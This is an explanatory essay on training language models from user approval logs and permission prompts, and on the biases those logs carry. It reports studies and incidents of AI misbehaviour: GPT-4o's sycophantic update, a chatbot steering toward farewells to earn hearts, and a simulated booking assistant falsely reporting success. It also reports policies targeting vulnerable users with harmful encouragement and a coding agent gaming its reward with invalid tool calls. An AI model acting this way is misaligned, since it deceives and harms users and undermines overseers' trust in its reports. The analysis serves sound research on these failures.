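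The design of the prompt matters too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved every action individually. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The table gives approval rates for the prompts that people saw:

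| Action outside the task | Approve each action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% (30 of 34) | 84% (37 of 44) | 100% (31 of 31) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% (12 of 34) | 41% (18 of 44) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Read private messages | 35% (12 of 34) | 43% (19 of 44) | 74% (17 of 23) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% (7 of 34) | 30% (13 of 44) | 48% (15 of 31) |
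| All seven actions | 40% (96 of 238) | 46% (142 of 308) | 67% (133 of 199) |

The third group's figures leave out people whose rules had already determined whether the action went ahead, and many of those people had chosen "never". With the rules counted as decisions, 148 of 245 actions (60%) went ahead, still well above 40%. The number of prompts does not explain the difference, since this group saw 10.9 on average and the first group saw 18. Yan compared whole designs, so the results do not show which feature was responsible. Assignment was also not fully random, because the last people recruited all joined the third group.

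Approval in this experiment still gave some information about whether the task required an action. The people who judged every action approved 94% of those the task required and 40% of those it did not. But the same action can have very different approval rates under two interface designs, so a developer who changes the interface partway through a log should not pair records from before and after the change.

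### The rater's state of mind

Tiredness and distress might also change what people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain may favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay any practical advice. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

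They propose five tests. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with exposure to distressing material, though only companies with records on individual raters can check this. Models trained on affected labels should show the pattern mainly when users are distressed, not on neutral questions. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should also offer more validation relative to practical suggestions, and refuse less often when a prompt is borderline between a safety problem and a request for support.

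The planned pilot would compare three stages of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts, with five responses per prompt. It can show only whether the proposed measures work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the new preference pairs for Tülu 3, so even a clear change after DPO would not show that human strain caused it. An approval log could support a more direct test, because it often records who clicked and when. A developer could check whether the same person's choices shift during a long session, though tired people may also ask different questions.

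### What the approver cannot see

Even an attentive and impartial approver can judge only what is visible. For example, OpenAI's robot won approval when it only appeared to grasp an object. If an approver values a response at the average reward of all responses that look the same, the bias b is that average minus the response's actual reward.

A slow program has two possible fixes. A fix that works has a reward of 2, and one that fails has a reward of 0. Some fixes come with a reported measurement, which the approver does not check. The approver knows from experience that 80% of fixes with a measurement work, compared with 50% of fixes without one.

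| | Works, no measurement | Fails, measurement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 2 | 0 |
| Reward the approver expects | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Bias b | −1.0 | +1.6 |

With full information, the working fix would win 88% of comparisons. Here it wins 35%, although the approver has made no error of reasoning.

Because the approver's expectations are accurate, b averages zero over the reference policy's fixes, and training on the approvals can still help. If half of the reference policy's fixes include a measurement, 65% of all its fixes work. At β = 0.1, nearly all of the ideal policy's fixes include a measurement, and 80% work. If the approver could see the results, close to 100% would work.

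That outcome depends on the measurements staying as trustworthy as before. The labels reward a reported number equally whether or not the fix works, and a network may learn to report numbers more easily than it learns to make working fixes. If only 30% of fixes with a measurement worked but approvers still believed 80% did, the same training would lower the share of working fixes from 40% to 30%.

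Permission prompts hide consequences in a similar way, because they typically show a command and not its effects. A user may approve an ordinary command to build a program without knowing that one of its components will read a private key. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information, with some overlap between the two. Because the study covers only reported failures, it does not show how often approval goes wrong.

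### Merged code

Code approvals are among the few that researchers can check, because they can run the accepted code afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that six coding agents had proposed for speeding up public software. Of the 1,105 that had been decided, 57% were merged into the project. No reason was given for 61% of the rejections.

When people merged changes from agents they had run themselves, they merged 209 of 306 within an hour, and 97% of these fast merges contain no human comment. One project owner took four minutes to merge a 19-line change that was supposed to store audio data so the program would not have to recompute it. The new code never stored the data, so the program kept recomputing it.

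The researchers ran the code before and after each of 30 merged changes. Eighteen changes gave a clear speedup, three gave a smaller speedup than claimed, and nine gave no significant speedup or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In one, a faster search worked well on large collections but could miss an item if the collection had been filled in descending order, which the project later fixed.

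Qi and colleagues chose these 30 partly because they were practical to test, so the proportions may not hold for merged code in general. They also ran 23 rejected changes, and the claimed improvement held up in only six. The researchers selected and measured the two groups differently, so these results do not show that maintainers picked the better changes. A useful comparison for DPO would require testing merged and rejected changes in the same way.

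A project's history was a much better predictor of whether a change was merged than the kind of problem the change addressed or the tests it included. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' changes accepted 33% of new ones, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Suppose two equally good changes are sent, one to each kind of project, and only one is approved. In 91% of such pairs, the approved change is the one sent to the project with the higher merge rate. This is the leniency problem again, and it cancels only if both changes address the same problem in the same project.

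An approver's decision may also depend on who wrote the change. In a project named crewAI, an agent called Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, received approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes later. A log of these events would contain both a rejection and an approval of identical code. The rejection was an automatic closure, not a human decision, and 37 of the 480 rejections in the study ended the same way.

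Deletions also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%), and the difference persisted among fixes by the same agent and among fixes to the same project. DPO could easily learn this preference. Approvers may favour deletions because they rightly value simpler code, or only because short deletions are easier to review.

### Better-informed verdicts

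One remedy is to ask for approval after the agent has acted. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them. The user sees which files changed instead of guessing the effects from a command, and can still undo everything. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users.

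A final review produces fewer verdicts, each covering many actions, so it is harder to tell which action earned the approval. It also cannot undo the reading of a secret, and it may miss faults in code that appear months later. Among the misuse reports that recorded when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed. Reviewing later would catch more problems, but the labels would then describe an older model.

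Developers can also measure outcomes directly. Qi and colleagues needed at most 30 minutes per change for their simpler test of rejected fixes. At that rate, testing all 1,262 changes would take about 630 hours of machine time, which is feasible. The harder problem is that many changes can't run in isolation. Seven of the 30 rejected changes they selected could not run, mostly because they needed a live database or a very large build.

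Measurements can also miss problems. The more thorough test of merged changes used 12 runs of each version at each of three workload sizes, and eight of the 30 changes were slower than the original code at one of those sizes. A test at a single size could have missed this, and a speed test alone would have missed all 14 unannounced changes in behaviour. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with the changes could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show that the fix had done anything. If a developer used such tests as the reward, training would favour changes with faults that the tests don't check for.

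Independent judges avoid the problem of users approving their own mistaken beliefs, and they can take time to check facts. But they cost money and may not know what the user wanted. A language model is cheaper, but it may carry over biases from the preferences it was trained on. In Yan's experiment, the screening model referred to the user all seven actions that were outside the task and three of the 11 that the task required. People then approved the seven outside actions 46% of the time. Some of those approvals were careless, but others probably reflected what people wanted. A judge who applied the written task strictly would have rejected the call to the airport, which 84% of that group allowed.

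## When the model shapes the approvals it learns from

The biases described so far are in a fixed log, but in a working product, users' reactions to the trained policy become the log that trains the next one. The policy can then raise its approval without doing better work. It can change the users who give approval, for example by getting them used to praise or driving away those who dislike it. It can also change what is recorded, by affecting when people click or which entries the developer keeps. The policy need not intend any of this, because training reinforces whatever tends to come before an approval.

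### Two rounds of flattery

In the earlier example, users chose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 62% of the time, a bias of 0.5. The reference policy flattered 10% of the time, and the ideal DPO policy at β = 1 flattered 15% of the time. Suppose the developer deploys that policy and trains again on the new log. The result depends on whether the second round keeps the original reference policy or uses the deployed one, and on whether the users' preferences have changed. If they have got used to flattery and now choose it 73% of the time, the bias rises to 1.

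| Flattering share after round two | Original reference policy | Deployed policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Users unchanged (bias 0.5) | 15% | 23% |
| Users changed (bias 1) | 23% | 33% |

If the users and the reference policy stay the same, the second round gives the same result as the first. Updating the reference policy compounds any reward, including a fixed bias. The bottom row shows the feedback loop, in which the second policy learns from labels that the first has altered. At β = 0.1 the loop adds little, because a single round already brings the share to 94%.

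In later rounds, the share of flattering answers may level off soon or climb much further. If the original reference policy and β = 1 are kept, and every extra ten percentage points of flattery in the deployed policy adds 0.2 to the users' bias, the share rises to 15%, then 17%, and levels off at 18%. If the same ten points add 0.5 to the bias, the share goes from 15% to 19% to 23%, passes half in the tenth round and levels off at about 92%. Nobody has measured how much flattery increases users' bias, so these figures only illustrate how different the outcomes can be after similar first rounds.

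*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that change their own data. It defines a stable point as one where retraining no longer changes the model. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that retraining can settle on a stable point much worse than the best available solution, even when the data respond to the model in a simple way.

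A single round of DPO on an old log avoids the loop but gives up fresh labels, which stopped the Atari agents from exploiting their reward network. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds with a fixed gold reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after three. Flattery could not change that judge's standards, but when people are the judges, the fresh labels that correct a policy's errors may also reflect its influence on them.

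### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

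A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. The flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 lower than the plain one's if the primary and thumbs signals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 higher if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

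OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small random group of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

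The A/B test was a weak check because it measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could not reveal a fault that raised approval. The update had also been trained partly on the thumbs ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy before deployment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

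OpenAI did not report what happens when only the thumbs signal is removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. The case also covers only one round of the feedback loop, because OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic model before another model could learn from users' reactions to it.

### "Love" reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried something similar on Meta's AI chatbot and published more of the numbers. Users can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one response in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had one. They again treated silence as rejection, counting each response without a heart as a negative example.

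They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A heart rate ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart rate among real users. However, the researchers had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show what would happen when they did.

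They then trained three versions, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and varying the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
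| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the policy got some of them unhelpfully. People often send a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and when one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with repeated farewells. The policy therefore changes the approval record by bringing conversations to the point where people tend to click.

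In absolute terms, the aggressive version earned fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 responses. Its tone became more cheerful, while its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems across 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, waiting instead for the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs up scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The researchers judged these signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose responses for the model to imitate.

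Version 12 showed why the team was cautious, even though its main reward came from trained annotators. A reward model fitted to user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one fitted to internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign against release.

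### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop for many rounds, with language models playing the users. In each round, these users talked to the current policy and rated it, and KTO then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Of the four cases here, this is the closest to training with DPO on an approval log.

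The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In one setting, it acted as a booking assistant whose tool always failed. Users could not see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the policy learned to encourage those habits. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to omit the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family developed them too.

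The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

Being rare offers these users little protection, probably because under DPO's formula the best policy for each prompt depends only on the reference policy and the preferences recorded for that prompt. If vulnerable users' prompts are recognisable, the best policy for those prompts is the same whether they make up 2% of the data or all of it. Rarity slows learning, but it also makes the change harder to detect in an average over all prompts. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer rises from 1% to 90%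 for those 2% and stays the same for everyone else. The KL divergence is 3.8 on their prompts but less than 0.08 averaged over all prompts.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the policy switched from lying to talking users out of their trips. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

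The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. They also call the dangerous-advice setting unrealistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have since studied real users of Anthropic's Claude. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, looking for cases where Claude might distort someone's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave such conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret.

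Some real users therefore do approve of responses that may harm them, at least before they notice the harm. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether training on these ratings produces targeting. They also tested a standard preference model, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Using its scores to choose the best of up to 32 responses did not much change the rate of potentially harmful ones. Its training had apparently removed most of the bias towards these responses found in the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but had not taught it to penalise them.

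Users can also exploit the loop deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model trained on that feedback spread false information.

### Cursor's Tab and Composer

The code editor Cursor runs a much faster loop. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

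0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the policy should stay silent when p is below 25%. Rolling out a new version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers had the same number of opportunities, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The benefit was fewer interruptions, which is what the developers wanted, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest a much larger gain.

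*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to avoid a negative reward. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call has a reward of 0 because it never enters the data. The developers fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

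In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, users rarely gave clarifying questions a thumbs up, so the bias was against asking them. In both products, the bias came from how the system recorded a question, regardless of whether the user needed to be asked.

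Cursor can release a new Composer version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. More of the agent's edits would also stay in the code if it avoided difficult ones, so interpreting the first figure also requires the number of edits attempted.

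### The case for live feedback

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training is worth the risk. A coding company can simulate a computer quite faithfully, but not the person using it, and a policy trained on simulated users also learns from the simulation's errors. Training on live data avoids those errors. It also keeps the training data close to the current policy, which Nie and colleagues found useful. Training on prompts from conversations with their latest model, instead of older versions, raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

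They also argue that real users expose cheating. In a simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score, but a real programmer whose task is unfinished will complain, and the developers can treat the complaint as a bug report. Cursor reports that its later model, Composer 2.5, found unexpected ways to game the reward in synthetic programming tasks.

This argument is good for failures that users notice and dislike. A broken tool call leaves the work undone, and someone will probably object. The argument is much weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy, and for a false booking confirmation, which they discover only after giving a rating. Even at Cursor, monitoring caught the excessive clarifying questions. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's broader warning from November 2026 that training rewards high scores instead of real help and that models are learning to game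 the grading.

### Which lessons apply to DPO

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which can discover an exploit by trying it during training, whereas one round of DPO on an old log cannot. If the log contains no broken tool calls, they are neither chosen nor rejected, so they can't earn a reward of 0, but nothing lowers their probability either. KTO is more vulnerable because, on tasks where users reject almost every edit, it shifts probability towards responses nobody has judged, which can include broken calls. Repeated rounds of either method could still lead to Composer's exploit, but more slowly.

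Meta's result with goodbyes applies more directly to DPO. Suppose a farewell is twice as likely to get a heart as other responses to the same prompt. When a farewell is paired with one of those responses and only one of the two has a heart, the farewell has it about twice as often as the other response. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the odds of a farewell by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which would raise the share of farewells from 0.72% to 88%. Real training would probably stop far short of that. Much of the doubling may also come from the prompt, because people say goodbye when a conversation is already ending. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes that part of the effect, but few logs contain many such pairs.

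DPO has no separate reward signals to reweight, but changing the mix of training pairs has a similar effect. In the flattery example, if half the pairs come from labellers who are indifferent between the two answers, the overall preference for flattery drops from 62% to 56%. At β = 0.1, the ideal flattering share then falls from 94% to a little over half. Adding more pairs from the approval log would weaken this restraint on flattery, much as the thumbs signal apparently did at OpenAI.

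A deployed model can also influence its own training through the prompts. In a later turn of a conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, and language models tend to copy the style of those replies. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history. Correcting the labels in a DPO dataset would not remove this influence.

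DPO lets developers pause before each round to inspect a fixed set of pairs. They could test whether the policy has changed its users' preferences by keeping a random group on the original model, then asking that group and users of the new model to judge the same pairs. A fixed bias would appear equally in both groups, while a stronger taste for flattery among users of the new model would be a sign of the feedback loop. The developers would also need to survey people who had stopped using the product, because the policy may have driven away those who disliked it.

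Work on recommender systems suggests a more ambitious remedy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts how a proposed policy would change users' preferences and penalises unwanted shifts during training. With simulated users, this kept preferences closer to where they started and to how they would have developed naturally. The method needs an accurate model of how people choose, which is hard to obtain for real users.
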